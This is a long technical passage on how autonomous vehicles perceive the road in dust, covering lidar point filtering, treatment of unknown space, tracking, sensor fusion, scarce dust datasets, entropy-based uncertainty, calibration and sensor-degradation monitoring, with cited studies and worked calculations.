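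### Filtering out dust

The first choice is which echo of each laser pulse the lidar keeps. The last echo can show more of what lies behind the dust than the strongest echo can, and the tunnel robot kept both. In thick dust, even the last echo comes from the dust, so later processing has to remove it.

The next step filters points by intensity. In the Autoware trials, a vehicle raised a dense dust cloud in front of traffic cones and a mannequin. Points with an intensity of 1 or lower closely matched the dust and the ground it obscured, while the cones and mannequin returned much higher values. Intensity scales differ between lidars, so the software marks weak points separately for each sensor before merging the point clouds. It deletes them only after finding the ground, because deleting them earlier would make the ground estimate unstable.

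The study presents these results as pictures and gives no error rates. It shows that an intensity filter can remove a dust cloud and keep some objects behind it, but not how often the filter would delete a real vehicle. Traffic cones are bright, so a dirty black car would be a harder test.

A rough calculation shows that the filter could delete dark cars along with the dust. It assumes that intensity is the percentage of light an object reflects, corrected for distance but not for dust. A black car then has an intensity of 4 in clear air. If visibility is 100 m and dust fills the whole path, its intensity falls to 1 at 23 m, and the lidar in the previous section's example would lose it at about 26 m even without the filter. Raising the threshold to 2 would remove more dust but would delete the black car from 12 m onwards. A white car would be unaffected, because the lidar would lose it before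 its intensity fell that low.

One way to remove fewer real objects along with the dust is to filter only near the sensor, where dust returns its strongest echoes. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes such a filter on search-and-rescue drones whose propellers stirred up dust. It deleted points with weak returns only within 5 m of the lidar, and the best settings depended on local conditions. On a car, the same filter would keep faint returns from vehicles more than 5 m away, but it would also keep any dust at that distance.

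Other filters remove isolated points. A statistical filter calculates the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbours and deletes points whose average is unusually large. A radius filter deletes points with too few neighbours within a set distance. According to *Low-complexity Point Cloud Filtering for LiDAR by PCA-based Dimension Reduction* (2020), statistical filters miss false points that form groups, as they do in dense dust, and radius filters can delete a lot of useful detail. A lidar whose beams are 0.2° apart places points 7 cm apart on a car's rear at 20 m, but 35 cm apart at 100 m. A filter that requires neighbours within 20 cm would keep the points on the near car and delete those on the far one. Some filters avoid this by widening the radius with distance.

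Dust also changes shape from scan to scan, so software can delete points that don't persist. *Autoware in Construction* considers searches for neighbouring points in space and time generally too slow for real-time use. At ten scans a second, requiring an object to appear in three scans delays its detection by at least 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels almost 7 m. The software may also delete a real car that appears in one scan and vanishes behind drifting dust in the next.

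A neural network can learn to combine such clues. Wei and colleagues trained several to label every lidar point as ground, dust, obstacle or wall. For the best network, the predicted and true dust points overlapped by 95.6%, compared with 86.2% for obstacles. These results are strong, but the test scans came from the same data collection as the training scans, and the network could do worse in a highway storm with different soil and traffic.

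### Unknown space is not free space

A lidar return from a truck 60 m away also shows that the path to the truck is clear. If the beam returns only from dust at 15 m, it provides no information about the road beyond 15 m. Deleting the dust point removes a false obstacle but leaves the road beyond it unmeasured.

Many driving systems therefore divide the area around the car into cells and mark each as occupied, free or unknown. The cells behind the deleted dust point should be marked unknown. If the software treats a missing point as an open path, it marks those cells as free, including any that contain a stopped truck. A plain object list makes this mistake easy because an empty road and a road with undetected objects produce the same list.

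Missing points alone are a poor warning, because some beams return nothing even in perfect weather, such as those aimed at the sky. In real scans from a roadside lidar, 30.8% of beams had no echo, according to *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026). But missing points can be dangerous. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) shows a case in which snow on the lidar blocked every measurement ahead although vehicles were on the road.

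A dust filter can record which beams it deleted points from, so that the planner can use the limits of the car's view. The planner must keep the car slow enough to stop within the space known to be free. With 15 m of free road and braking at 8 m/s², the maximum speed is 56 km/h even if the brakes respond instantly. Treating all unknown space as blocked would be too cautious, because the car would stop for every wisp of dust. *Autoware in Construction* did not test how the truck's software treats the space behind deleted dust.

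### Tracking a car through a gap

Tracking software links detections of the same object over time. It stores each object's position and speed, predicts where the object will be in the next scan and looks for a match near that spot. If it finds none, it can rely on the prediction for a while, which helps when a swirl of dust briefly hides the car ahead.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 40 m apart, when dust hides the lead car from the other car's sensors. At that moment, the lead driver brakes at 5 m/s². After two seconds without measurements, a constant-speed prediction puts the lead car 60 m farther along the road, but it has covered only 50 m. The error is

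½ × 5 m/s² × (2 s)² = 10 m

The gap has shrunk to 30 m, and the lead car is 10 m/s slower than the tracker's estimate. If the lead car keeps braking, it will stop after another 40 m. That gives the following car 70 m to stop, so it must immediately brake at 6.4 m/s² or more to avoid a collision. The error in the lead car's predicted position grows with the square of time, from 2.5 m after one second to 22.5 m after three.

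The tracker may also fail to recognise the lead car when it reappears. If it accepts only matches within 5 m of the prediction, it will start a new track for the car and may keep the old one as a phantom 10 m farther ahead. A wider search area would solve this but could link the track to dust or to a car in the next lane. Developers also have to decide how long to keep a track without measurements, because dropping it too soon removes the hidden car from the object list, while keeping it too long leaves a car on the list that may have left the road.

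Better tracking software cannot fully make up for poor detection. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) compared two trackers on video of drones and found that performance in fog depended mainly on the detector and much less on the choice of tracker. The same probably applies to cars in dust, although a drone against the sky is a simpler target than a car in traffic.

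### Combining sensors

A radar that still detects the lead car could close such a gap, provided the software combines the sensors well. In early fusion, the software merges raw data before it looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the resulting object lists. Many systems combine data at a point in between, by extracting patterns from each sensor's data and placing them on a shared map seen from above. *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this bird's-eye view as a mainstream approach.

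Merging data early preserves faint clues that a separate detector might discard, but it also lets bad data from one sensor affect the whole network, as *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) points out. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) makes the same criticism of merging at the intermediate stage.

Losing lidar data can severely impair a detector that also uses cameras. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested several such detectors with all lidar data removed. It measured mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. One widely used system, BEVFusion, fell from 68.5 to 0.2 even though its cameras still worked, because the network had learned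 to depend on lidar. A detector built for cameras alone scored 34.9.

Training can reduce this dependence. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) trained a modified BEVFusion on a mixture of camera-only, lidar-only and combined data. In the paper's tests, the modified model scored 20.0 without lidar, compared with 1.1 for the original, and 64.5 without cameras, compared with 56.4. *MambaFusion* (2026), which also left out sensors at random during training, retained 67% of its mAP without lidar and 85% without cameras.

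However, a dusty sensor usually keeps sending data. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, studied detectors whose cameras and lidar were still running but supplied poor data. In simulated fog, one detector's score for cars fell from 85.9 to 45.1 and another's from 78.6 to 63.0, so the detector that was better in clear air was worse in fog. Adding a small network to correct the camera features raised the fog scores to 61.3 and 68.7.

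Bad data from one sensor can make the combined result worse than leaving that sensor out. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), adding very dark camera images to intact lidar data lowered a detection score from 0.693 to 0.679, although adding images with most other camera faults did not lower it. In *RAF* (2026), adding a camera to detectors that used lidar and radar consistently helped in normal weather, but in bad weather it lowered one detector's 3D score in five of seven conditions.

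Late fusion limits the spread of bad data, but the car still needs a rule for when sensors disagree. Suppose each of two sensors misses 20% of vehicles and reports a phantom in 5% of scenes, and their errors are independent. If the car accepts an object that either sensor reports, it misses 4% of vehicles but has phantoms in almost 10% of scenes. If it accepts only objects that both report, phantoms fall to 0.25% of scenes, but it misses 36% of vehicles. In dust, camera and lidar errors are not independent because the same cloud weakens both, so accepting either sensor's report would miss more than 4% of vehicles.

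Late fusion isn't always more robust than early fusion. *Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments* (2025) compared the two using lidars and cameras at several roadside positions. Early fusion scored 0.654 in sunshine and 0.585 in heavy snow, while late fusion scored 0.423 and 0.326. Early fusion probably benefited from combining several views of the same object, which a single car doesn't have.

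Park and colleagues' network has separate camera, lidar and combined branches and selects one for each object. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) also uses an estimate of overall conditions, such as weather, in this selection. Other systems give less weight to a sensor when its detector is less certain, which works only if a failing detector becomes uncertain instead of confidently wrong. In thick dust, choosing between camera and lidar may help little because both perform poorly. Adding radar is more promising. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* found that sensor combinations with radar performed better in fog and snow, though it did not test dust.

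### Datasets with real dust

Detectors learn from labelled examples, and few of these show dust. *DAWN* (2020) was an early collection of traffic photographs that included sandstorms. *URScenes* covers unstructured roads in eight conditions, one of them dusty. *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes deserts but lists only rain, snow, fog and sun as weather, so even desert recordings may lack dust.

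| Dataset | What it shows | Amount of dust |
|---|---|---|
| *DAWN* | Photographs of traffic | Sandstorms are one of four weather types in 1,000 images |
| RB-Dust | Photographs of dust raised by a tractor | 200 images |
| *XWOD* | Road photographs and dash-cam frames | 560 of 10,010 images show haze, sand or dust |
| *LiDARDustX* | Lidar scans from mines and quarries | More than 80% of 30,000 scans |
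| *URScenes* | Unstructured roads | One of eight conditions in over 28,000 labelled samples |

None of these datasets is known to contain lidar scans of a dust storm on a public highway.

The camera detector that Chen and colleagues tested had a mean average precision (mAP) of 29.9 in haze, sand and dust, compared with 53.8 across all weather. Newer and larger detectors did not consistently perform better on the dataset as a whole. The lidar detectors that Wei and colleagues tested lost between 9.9 and 18.1 points in dust, even though their training data included dusty scans. CenterPoint, the type of detector that Autoware uses by default, fell from 75.3 to 57.2. The best detector, LiSD, fell from 86.5 to 76.4.

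The camera and lidar scores are not comparable because the scenes, object classes and scoring rules differ. Neither group sorted its results by visibility, so the scores don't show how performance changes as dust thickens. Dust affects some tasks less. In *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025), software that labelled the areas of an off-road image scored 87.5% by day and 85.6% in dust. Large areas of ground are probably easier to recognise through dust than distant vehicles.

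### Restored images and synthetic dust

Developers who lack dusty training data can try to clean the image before detection. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) reports that one restoration method raised a detector's mAP from 50.5 to 77.9 on artificial haze, but only from 42.6 to 45.5 on real haze. Restoration software can learn to reverse the simple formula that artificial haze follows, but real haze is less regular.

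Training the detector on bad-weather images seems to work better than restoring the images first. *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025) concludes from earlier research that restoration generally gives worse results. The 2026 drone study likewise found training on foggy images more reliable. Restoration helped mainly when the detector had not yet adapted to fog. It could also distort the small image regions needed to detect distant objects, and a stopped vehicle far ahead on a highway would also occupy a small region.

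Some evidence favours restoration. *Degradation-Aware All-in-One Image Restoration via Latent Prior Encoding* (2025) improved detection by an average of 3.2 percentage points over other restoration methods. But that comparison doesn't show whether restoration beats retraining the detector, and the tests did not include dust. *Improved Partial Differential Equation and Fast Approximation Algorithm* (2025) restored dust-storm photographs, increasing contrast but discolouring some images. It measured image quality, not whether a detector found more vehicles.

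The alternative is to add artificial dust to clear data and train on that. For cameras, this can be very crude. *Sand dust image data* used Photoshop to recolour hazy photographs until they looked dusty. A detector trained on such images may learn to cope with a yellow tint but not with the uneven density of a real dust cloud.

Lian, Sun and colleagues simulate dusty lidar data by modelling the laser pulse and the spread of its beam (*LIDAR Point Cloud Augmentation for Dusty Weather Based on a Physical Simulation*). Even for fog, which researchers have studied far more than dust, *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) finds no established standard for simulating lidar data.

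More detailed recordings could improve both simulations and filters. An ordinary lidar reduces each returning signal to one or a few points, but a full-waveform lidar stores the signal's whole shape. In that shape, a weak peak from a car may still stand out behind the broad echo from fog. *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides 7,500 such recordings in real fog, compared with 13 in the largest earlier collection it lists. A similar collection from real dust would let researchers check how often a filter deletes a vehicle along with the dust.

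## What is a high-entropy scene, and does entropy show that the car cannot see?

Entropy measures how evenly something spreads across a set of possibilities. In automated driving, the word has three meanings. Image entropy measures how evenly a picture's pixels spread across brightness levels. Predictive entropy measures how evenly a model's probabilities spread across the possible answers, such as "truck", "car" and "dust". People also call a scene high-entropy when they mean only that it looks chaotic or unfamiliar.

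Image entropy and predictive entropy use the same formula:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The term p is the share of pixels at one brightness level for an image, or the probability of one answer for a model. Σ means adding up the terms for all levels or answers, and the result is in bits.

Suppose a model gives an object a probability of 0.9 of being a truck, 0.05 of being a car and 0.05 of being dust. The truck term contributes 0.14 bits and the other two 0.22 each, so the predictive entropy is about 0.57 bits. With three possible answers, entropy is highest, at about 1.58 bits, when all are equally likely, and it is zero when one has a probability of 1.

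Used loosely, "high-entropy" describes a scene that looks chaotic. This meaning has no formula, and it can be misleading about how well a car can see. A construction site full of cones, workers and machines looks chaotic, but a car's sensors can detect all of it on a clear day. A wall of dust looks almost uniform, yet it hides the road.

### How dust changes image entropy

A digital image's entropy is 8 bits if its pixels are spread evenly over all 256 grey levels, and 4 bits if they are spread evenly over only 16.

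Dust confines pixels to fewer brightness levels because, in the camera model described earlier, the brightness difference between two objects at the same distance shrinks in proportion to transmittance. When visibility is 100 m, objects 50 m away keep 22% of their contrast. If their pixels filled all 256 levels in clear air, they now fill about 57, which allows at most 5.8 bits of entropy. The pixels of objects 100 m away fill about 13 levels, which allows at most 3.7 bits. The entropy of the whole picture falls less because the road just ahead of the car keeps most of its contrast.

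Real photographs show this narrowing. *Sand dust image visibility enhancement algorithm via fusion strategy* (Si, Yang and Liu, 2022) reports that the pixel values in each colour channel of sand-dust images cluster within a limited range. *No-Reference Quality Assessment of Contrast-Distorted Images using Contrast Enhancement* (2019) associates high contrast with evenly spread pixel values and high entropy.

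The ordinary entropy of grey levels is a weak measure of fog density. *Fog Density Evaluation by Combining Image Grayscale Entropy and Directional Entropy* (2023) compared three photographs with visibly different amounts of fog, and their entropy varied by only 0.62 bits. A version that pairs each pixel's brightness with the average of its eight neighbours varied by 3.31 bits. This version worked best in light fog, while the variety of edge directions in the image was more informative in heavy fog. A combination of the two measures sorted test images into four fog classes with 79% accuracy. But people had assigned the correct classes by eye, so the study does not show how entropy relates to visibility in metres.

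According to the paper, entropy also depends on what is in the picture. A picture of a bare desert highway under a cloudless sky may have low entropy even in perfect visibility. A moving car can't easily allow for this, because it rarely has a clear picture of the same place for comparison.

High entropy doesn't prove that a camera can see, either. Shuffling all the pixels of a photograph wouldn't change its grey-level entropy. An image of random noise can have nearly 8 bits of entropy and show nothing of the road.

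### Using entropy to weight sensors

Image entropy is a poor measure of visibility, but it can help software decide which sensor data to use. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues built a detector that combines a camera, a gated camera, lidar and radar, and recorded test data over 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe.

The software converts each sensor's data into an image from the camera's viewpoint, then calculates the entropy of each 16-by-16-pixel patch. A small part of the network uses these values to calculate weights between 0 and 1 and multiplies the sensor's features by them. This lets the network give less weight to features from low-entropy patches and more to those from high-entropy patches. High entropy here indicates useful detail, unlike high predictive entropy, which indicates an uncertain prediction.

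The researchers trained the detector only on clear-weather recordings, made by day and night. During training, they randomly removed sensors and set their entropy to zero, so the network had to learn to work without them. They then tested it in weather that was not in the training data. The table gives its average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, for cars that are moderately difficult to detect.

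| Weather | All sensors, with entropy | All sensors, without entropy | Camera alone | Lidar alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 85.6 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 57.3 |
| Light fog | 88.0 | 81.1 | 78.5 | 54.8 |
| Dense fog | 81.5 | 77.3 | 78.3 | 25.2 |
| Snow or rain | 83.7 | 79.1 | 74.4 | 52.3 |

In dense fog, the combined detector was worse than the camera alone until the researchers added entropy. Even then, the camera alone scored slightly higher on the easiest cars, 87.9 compared with 87.7. Entropy improved the score by 5.3 points in clear weather but only 4.2 in dense fog, so it may help mainly by identifying the informative parts of any scene rather than by recognising bad weather.

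The method might work less well in dust. An area without lidar echoes has zero entropy, so the network can learn to ignore it. A dust cloud that returns many scattered false points could have high entropy, and the network might then give those points more weight. The method worked despite the false points that fog produces, but nobody seems to have repeated the test in dust. The detector also doesn't warn when its sensors have failed, a problem that Bijelic and colleagues left to future research.

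Later systems use other signals for the same purpose. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) uses variance, another measure of spread. *RAF* weights sensors by their reliability, which made its detectors less vulnerable to camera images spoiled by bad weather. In its tests, adding lidar to one camera-and-radar detector raised the score from 41.5 to 66.4, so a car shouldn't simply ignore its lidar in bad weather.

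### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

High predictive entropy can have two causes. The dust may hide so much of an object, such as a truck, that no model could identify it, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. Or the object may be fairly visible, but the model has never learned what it looks like through dust, which they call epistemic uncertainty.

To separate them, developers can use an ensemble, a group of models that perform the same task. A deep ensemble consists of networks that start training from different random settings. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes it as the standard against which researchers compare other methods. Five networks are common, since each one is a full model to train and run, and using more than five brings little benefit.

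The usual calculation first averages the models' probabilities and takes the entropy of the result. This total splits into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the individual models + disagreement

The average entropy reflects noise in the data, while disagreement between the models reflects gaps in what they have learned. The table shows three ensembles, each with four models that classify an object as a truck or dust.

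| Each model's probability of "truck" | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

The total entropy is 1 bit in every row. When all four models give 50/50, this suggests that the data do not settle the question. When two models give "truck" a probability of 1 and the other two give "dust" a probability of 1, at least two are wrong, and better training might help. When two models give "truck" a probability of 0.8 and the other two give it 0.2, their most likely answers still differ, but the calculation counts most of the uncertainty as noise.

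This is one reason the split is controversial. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that neither the two parts nor their sum is a suitable measure of uncertainty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) discusses a benchmark in which the two estimates ranked a set of small photographs in almost the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.88. The method may have failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, or the noisy photographs may also have been the unfamiliar ones. A better test is to change only one kind of uncertainty and check whether the estimate of the other stays the same.

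The boundary also depends on the car's equipment. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the split as a modelling convention, because the same uncertainty can count as noise for one model and ignorance for another. A model that has only camera data cannot learn to detect a truck that dust hides completely, but it can if the car also has radar.

The distinction helps developers decide whether to collect more training data in dust or add a sensor. It matters less once a car is approaching dust, because either kind of uncertainty is a reason to slow down.

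### When a model is wrong but certain

Entropy is low when a model assigns a high probability to the wrong answer, so it does not reveal the error. A classification network calculates a raw score for each class. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 4, 1 and 1 become probabilities of about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, with an entropy of 0.53 bits.

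Now suppose an unfamiliar swirl of dust produces scores of 8, 2 and 2. The highest probability rises to 99.5%, and entropy falls to 0.05 bits. Softmax always divides 100% of the probability among the classes the model was trained on, even if the image belongs to none of them. If "truck" has the highest score, the car detects a phantom obstacle even though entropy is close to zero.

A missed object is a bigger problem. If dust hides a truck so well that the detector draws no box around it, there are no probabilities from which to calculate the truck's entropy, and the average entropy of the scene may even fall. For example, if a nearby car has an entropy of 0.1 bits and a faint truck has 0.9, the average is 0.5. If the detector then misses the truck, the average drops to 0.1, even though the scene has become more dangerous.

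Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that an ensemble can fail in the same way (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). They tested whether five camera detectors could recognise a stop sign as a car approached it. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the detectors' probabilities, not by entropy, and counted any probability below 0.20 as zero.

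In the simulator, the car travelled at 48 km/h and needed 25.55 m to stop. The researchers judged perception safe if the average probability reached 0.75 before that point and stayed there. They tested 972 combinations of weather and obstructions, then 1,056 more that included harsher conditions. Fog and a low sun impaired detection more than any other weather or lighting factor.

They also made two drives in a real car while a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 16 km/h, the average probability was above 0.75 from about 28 m away. About 10 m from the sign, it suddenly dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 and the detectors disagreed strongly, so disagreement would have been a useful warning in this case.

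The car had no such warning at 40 km/h. From 39 m away until the car reached its stopping distance of 19 m, all five detectors missed the sign, so the average probability was about zero and the detectors hardly disagreed. The average did not reach 0.75 until the car was about 13 m away.

Some simulations had the same problem. In one with thick fog, a low sun and an altered sign, the average probability was about 0.02 at the stopping distance. Five probabilities with that average can't have a standard deviation above 0.05, so disagreement must have been small at that point, although Vassilev and colleagues describe it as exceptionally wide over almost the whole approach.

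Vassilev and colleagues conclude that a low average together with low disagreement can indicate that the whole system has failed. They could recognise this failure because they knew there was a sign. A car doesn't know this in advance, and the five detectors should produce the same zeros on a road without a sign.

Dust could easily cause this kind of agreement. If all the models use the same camera image, adding more of them can't restore the light that dust has removed. The five detectors had also learned from the same photographs, so they may have missed some of the same things. The study did not test dust, and its simulator simplifies weather, but the problem doesn't depend on what blocks the view.

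*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in tests on tables of numbers. It compared 17 methods of estimating uncertainty on 13 datasets constructed so that the correct uncertainty could be calculated. Most methods followed the spread of plausible answers more closely than the model's expected error. They missed bias, which can make a model's predictions consistent but wrong.

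Disagreement is still worth monitoring. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* cites research on automated driving in which high epistemic uncertainty helped predict accidents. An alarm based on disagreement can therefore catch some failures, but the road may not be clear even when the alarm doesn't sound.

### Correcting the probabilities

Calibration can reduce misplaced certainty by adjusting a model's probabilities to match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives many objects a 0.8 probability of being trucks, about 80% of them are trucks.

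A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number. If the scores are 8, 2 and 2, dividing them by 2 lowers the highest probability from 99.5% to 91%. Developers choose the number using images left out of the model's training. If those images show clear weather, the correction may be wrong in dust. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a calibrated model can still make wrong predictions with high confidence when conditions change.

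Calibration also can't help when a detector scores a swirl of dust higher than a stopped truck, as in the previous section's example. Temperature scaling would change both scores, but the dust would still score higher.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies using a different minimum score for each type of weather. This is meant to recover objects that a detector misses in bad weather, without retraining the detector. The method puts a statistical limit on the expected share of missed objects, and the paper reports the resulting increase in false detections.

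Using this method in dust would require enough labelled dust images to choose the minimum score. Real bad-weather test sets are small, according to the paper, and one fog set has 101 images. The car would also have to recognise dust before it could switch to the right setting. Lowering the minimum score recovers faint detections, but it cannot reveal a truck that leaves no trace in the image.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that this guarantee also depends on the data behind it. It holds only if the images used to set it up are statistically interchangeable with those the car captures later, so a guarantee based on fog images would not automatically apply to dust.

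Tests of calibration in bad weather still tend to omit dust. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) examines how reliable detectors' confidence is when they are trained only on clear daytime scenes and tested in fog, rain and snow and at night.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is

Another approach is to measure how much an image differs from the training data. Researchers call an image that differs too much "out of distribution". The simplest out-of-distribution score is the highest probability the model assigns to any class, but this misses the same confident errors that entropy misses.

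Converting the raw scores to probabilities discards their overall level. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so 14, 11 and 11 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 1. An energy score also depends on the overall level, so it can distinguish an image that strongly resembles a known class from one that resembles that class only slightly more than the others.

Other methods use the network's features, the numbers it calculates from an image before choosing an answer. Suppose one feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the training images. If a dusty image gives 18, it is four standard deviations from the average. The Mahalanobis distance D extends this idea to many features:

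D² = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of features from the new image and μ is the list of their averages in the training data. The matrix S describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The superscript T turns the list of differences into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number.

A feature distance can cover a whole image, so it can raise an alarm even when the detector finds no objects. It also takes less compute than an ensemble because it needs only one network. A method called Deep Deterministic Uncertainty measures ignorance by the density of training examples near the new image, and noise by predictive entropy.

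The distance is useful only if the network gives dusty and clear images different features. Some methods constrain training so that very different images get very different features. One of these, the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process, was one of the two best methods in tests by Wizgall and colleagues. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the reliability of single-network methods depends heavily on the network's design and training.

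Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would not measure visibility. A clear road with strange rock formations beside it could trigger an alarm even though the car can see well. If developers train the network on thousands of dusty images, dust becomes familiar and the unfamiliarity score falls, but a truck 100 m away in thick dust is just as hard to see.

### Mapping uncertainty across the road

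Software can calculate entropy for every pixel, or for every cell of a map around the car, so that the measure doesn't depend on detected objects. In a camera image, a network can estimate the probability that each pixel is road, vehicle or sky. A patch of dust may have high entropy even if the detector finds no object there. But the network may label the dust as sky with high probability, which gives low entropy.

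The map of occupied, free and unknown cells described earlier deals more directly with hidden vehicles. Suppose it divides the lane ahead into 100 cells, each 1 m long. In clear air, each cell has a 1% probability of being occupied, which gives an entropy of 0.08 bits per cell and about 8 bits for the whole lane.

Now dust blocks the lidar's view beyond 15 m. If the software knows nothing about the 85 cells farther away, it should give each one a 50% probability of being occupied, which adds 1 bit of entropy per cell. The total rises to about 86 bits. The car can then recognise a problem even if a truck hidden in one of those cells is missing from its object list.

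If the software marks the hidden cells as free instead, the total stays at 8 bits. High entropy can also have an ordinary cause, such as a truck blocking the view of the road in front of it. The planner therefore needs the locations of the uncertain cells, not just their total entropy.

Such a map also needs a reliable estimate of how far each sensor can detect a vehicle in the current conditions. If dust has cut the lidar's range for a black car to 26 m, as in the earlier example, getting no echo from 40 m no longer shows that the lane is free there. Entropy can reflect that uncertainty only after the software has recognised the loss of range.

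## How can a car tell that its sensors have degraded, and how reliably?

A lidar in a dust storm usually keeps delivering scans on time, but the list of objects detected in them may look like the list for an empty road. Degradation detection is the part of the driving system that checks whether the data are still reliable, using a sensor's own measurements, comparisons between sensors or information from outside the car. A model's uncertainty about its outputs is a poor substitute because it can stay low when the sensors have failed.

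*From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* (2026), a review of sensor systems for automated cars, distinguishes a sensor's health from its usefulness for the current task. A camera in dense fog may work perfectly but not show the road. A lidar with a blocked rear-facing sector is unhealthy, but this hardly matters on a highway unless the car has to reverse. The review also argues that no single statistic can reliably reveal a sensor's health.

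### Matching the monitor to the fault

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, published by researchers at the Politecnico di Milano in November 2026, sorts sensor faults into five categories by root cause. The table lists the categories and the checks that the paper suggests.

| Category | Example | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | An ageing laser sends weaker pulses | Health measurements for each sensor |
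| Environmental | Dust in the air or dirt on the sensor window | Health measurements and comparisons between sensors |
| Calibration | Vibration turns the lidar slightly out of position | Consistency between sensors |
| Software | A camera keeps repeating its last image | Timestamps and the order of images |
| Synergistic (several causes interacting) | A misaligned lidar in fog | Hard to catch with checks designed for single faults |

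Airborne dust and dirt on the sensor window are both environmental faults, but a car can wash off only the dirt. The paper places hardware, calibration and software faults mainly under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and environmental faults under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when equipment works as designed but doesn't perform well enough. A sensor could therefore pass a self-test that checks only for malfunctions, even in a dust storm.

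The faster a fault develops, the less time a monitor has to observe it before raising an alarm. A monitor for an ageing laser can compare data over weeks, but one for dust may have only a few seconds.

### Visibility from camera contrast

A car can use the camera model described earlier to measure visibility. As the car approaches a dark object through dust, the object stands out more from the horizon, at a rate that depends on the extinction coefficient α.

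Suppose the horizon has a brightness of 100, a parked black car 5, and visibility is 100 m. The camera records the parked car as 84.3 from 60 m away and 71.4 from 40 m. Its difference from the horizon grows from 15.7 to 28.6 over those 20 m, so

α = ln(28.6 / 15.7) / 20 m ≈ 0.03 per metre

This corresponds to the correct visibility of 100 m. The calculation requires the true brightness of the horizon but not of the parked car. If the software sets the horizon at 102 instead of 100, the result is about 110 m. With measurements from 100 m and 80 m away, where contrast is weaker, the same mistake gives about 130 m.

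To keep such errors from spreading, *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (Ding, Mota and colleagues, 2025) estimates α, the horizon's brightness and the true brightness of many landmarks together. A stereo camera measures distance by comparing the views from two lenses. The software follows landmarks from image to image and finds the values that best fit all the measurements, then discards measurements that fit badly and recalculates. It updates the estimate every 5 m, which would be six times a second at 30 m/s.

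They tested the method on simulated driving images with visibility from 30 to 80 m. On two of the image sets, the typical errors in α were 11% and 21%. A 21% error in either direction would make a true visibility of 50 m read as 41 or 63 m. They also recorded 43 minutes of driving in real fog in Scotland, but judged those results only qualitatively.

The method might work less well on a desert highway. It estimated the horizon's brightness poorly on simulated country roads with few landmarks, and when surrounding vehicles moved at about the same speed as the car. It works only in daytime and assumes that the fog around the car is uniform, which is false at the edge of a dust cloud, where the car most needs the estimate.

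### What the lidar's returns reveal

The simplest lidar monitor counts the points in each scan. In *MUSES* (2024), a driving dataset recorded in different kinds of weather, an average scan had 62,862 points in clear weather and 41,377 in fog, a drop of 34%. The number of points more than 40 m away fell by 83%, from about 7,960 to 1,360. In snow, the number of distant points also fell, but the total was slightly higher than in clear weather, so a monitor that used only the total would have missed the loss of distant points.

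Distant points can also be scarce because there is nothing far away to reflect the laser, as on an open desert road. Sunlight reduces the number of detected echoes too, because it adds noise that hides weak ones. *Weather Classification Using an Automotive LIDAR Sensor* (Vargas Rivero, Gerbich and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 257 first echoes per scan at night and 190 by day, both in clear weather, a drop of 26%.

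The number of returns can also stay high when the lidar detects objects poorly, because some returns may come from the dust. In the wheelchair tests described earlier, fine dust reduced the lidar's returns only slightly. *AVD* cautions that this result shows only that echoes came back from nearby, not that the lidar detected its target.

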